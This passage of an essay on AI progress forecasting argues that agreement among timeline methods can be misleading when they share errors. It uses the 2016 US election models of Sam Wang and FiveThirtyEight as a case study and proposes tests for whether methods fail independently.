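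The methods could also rest on a wrong explanation of why Anthropic sped up. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Under a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, with no change in how much AI helps. Methods that attribute the whole acceleration to AI would then all overestimate the effect of further automation.

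Agreement between people can have the same problem, because when many forecasters change their views in response to one report, their new agreement is mostly a single piece of evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that many people had shortened their timelines in response to the METR report, and thought they should have done much of this months earlier.

### The 2016 presidential election

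Two days before the 2016 US presidential election, Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of beating Donald Trump, while FiveThirtyEight gave her 60–70%. The forecasts differed because the two models treated shared polling errors differently. Trump won.

State and national polls can agree and both be wrong, because they can miss the same voters. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, began by arguing that a Clinton loss would be "a giant surprise" because state polls, national polls and early voting all pointed to her winning.

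Wang's model combined the state polls and calculated that they would all have to move 2.6 percentage points in the same direction to make the race a toss-up. Errors that differ from state to state tend to cancel out, so Clinton's chance depended mainly on the likely size of an error common to all the states. Wang thought this error would be under one point, and one of his estimates, based on six past presidential elections, put the average at 0.6 points.

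He admitted that choosing this number was "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". Assuming an error of 1.1 points would have given Clinton a 95% chance of winning. He came to think this more reasonable, but didn't change the forecast so late. Assuming an error of 5 points would have made his model about as uncertain as FiveThirtyEight's, but he saw no precedent for a miss that large against the front-runner.

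Trump won the 2016 US presidential election. In *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, Novak notes that FiveThirtyEight's and Princeton's models had favoured the same candidate in all fifty states and were wrong about the same five. They differed only in how uncertain they were. Five misses was the most likely number under FiveThirtyEight's model and near the upper end of the range under Princeton's, so the result favours FiveThirtyEight's model by a little over 3 to 1.

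That test ignores the connections between states, so Novak also compared the national forecasts. If Trump's chance was 18% under FiveThirtyEight's model and 1% under Princeton's, someone who trusted the models equally beforehand would favour FiveThirtyEight's by 18 to 1 after the result. Novak thought the true ratio was probably nearer 18 than 3. The 18% looks low, because Wang reported 60–70% for Clinton. That leaves Trump at least 30%, which would make the odds at least 30 to 1. The result is strong evidence that Princeton allowed too little for shared error, though a single election can't show that FiveThirtyEight had the right probability.

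Novak uses 100 bets to illustrate how much shared causes matter. If the bets are independent and each has a 50% chance of winning, the probability of winning all of them is about 1 in 10^30. If one hidden coin flip settles every bet, someone who has spotted the pattern can win all 100 half the time, so 100 wins are no more impressive than one.

Wang could estimate the shared error from several past elections and still set it too low. Timeline forecasters have no past arrivals of an Automated Coder to learn from, so they should be more cautious about assuming that their methods fail independently.

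### Testing whether methods are independent

A forecaster can copy Giddings and Mangano by supposing that one method's main assumption is false and checking whether the others still work. If effective compute doesn't determine capability, none of the three anchoring methods can produce a date. Lifland and colleagues' simpler uplift calculation still works, because it only extends the trend in uplift over time. With Kokotajlo's inputs it gave May 2028, six months after his final median. Having both forecasts therefore gives some protection against a mistake about effective compute, but none against a mistake in his estimate of uplift.

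His estimate of 2 times lies between the 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff and the 1.04 to 1.2 times in a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Starting at 1.2 instead of 2 adds more than two doublings, or about a year at his doubling time of 5 months. If leaving out one company's data changes a method's date this much, other methods that use the same data shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

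Different people should also choose the inputs for different methods, without seeing one another's numbers or the resulting dates. Before running anything, they should commit to publishing every result, because a group that drops or revises the methods that disagree will end up with agreement. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove many errors, but it works best for calculation mistakes. Two teams that both assume computing power will keep growing at its current rate can replicate each other's results exactly and both be wrong.

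The most direct check is whether the methods have been wrong at the same time before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Agreement between superforecasters and AI experts at the start of that period would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

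Every quarter, forecasters could run the same check on their own methods by predicting METR's next time horizon, the next uplift survey result and the next revenue figure. If each prediction misses badly 30% of the time and the misses are independent, all three should miss in the same quarter about once in nine years. Two such quarters out of ten would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so they would be good evidence of a shared cause.
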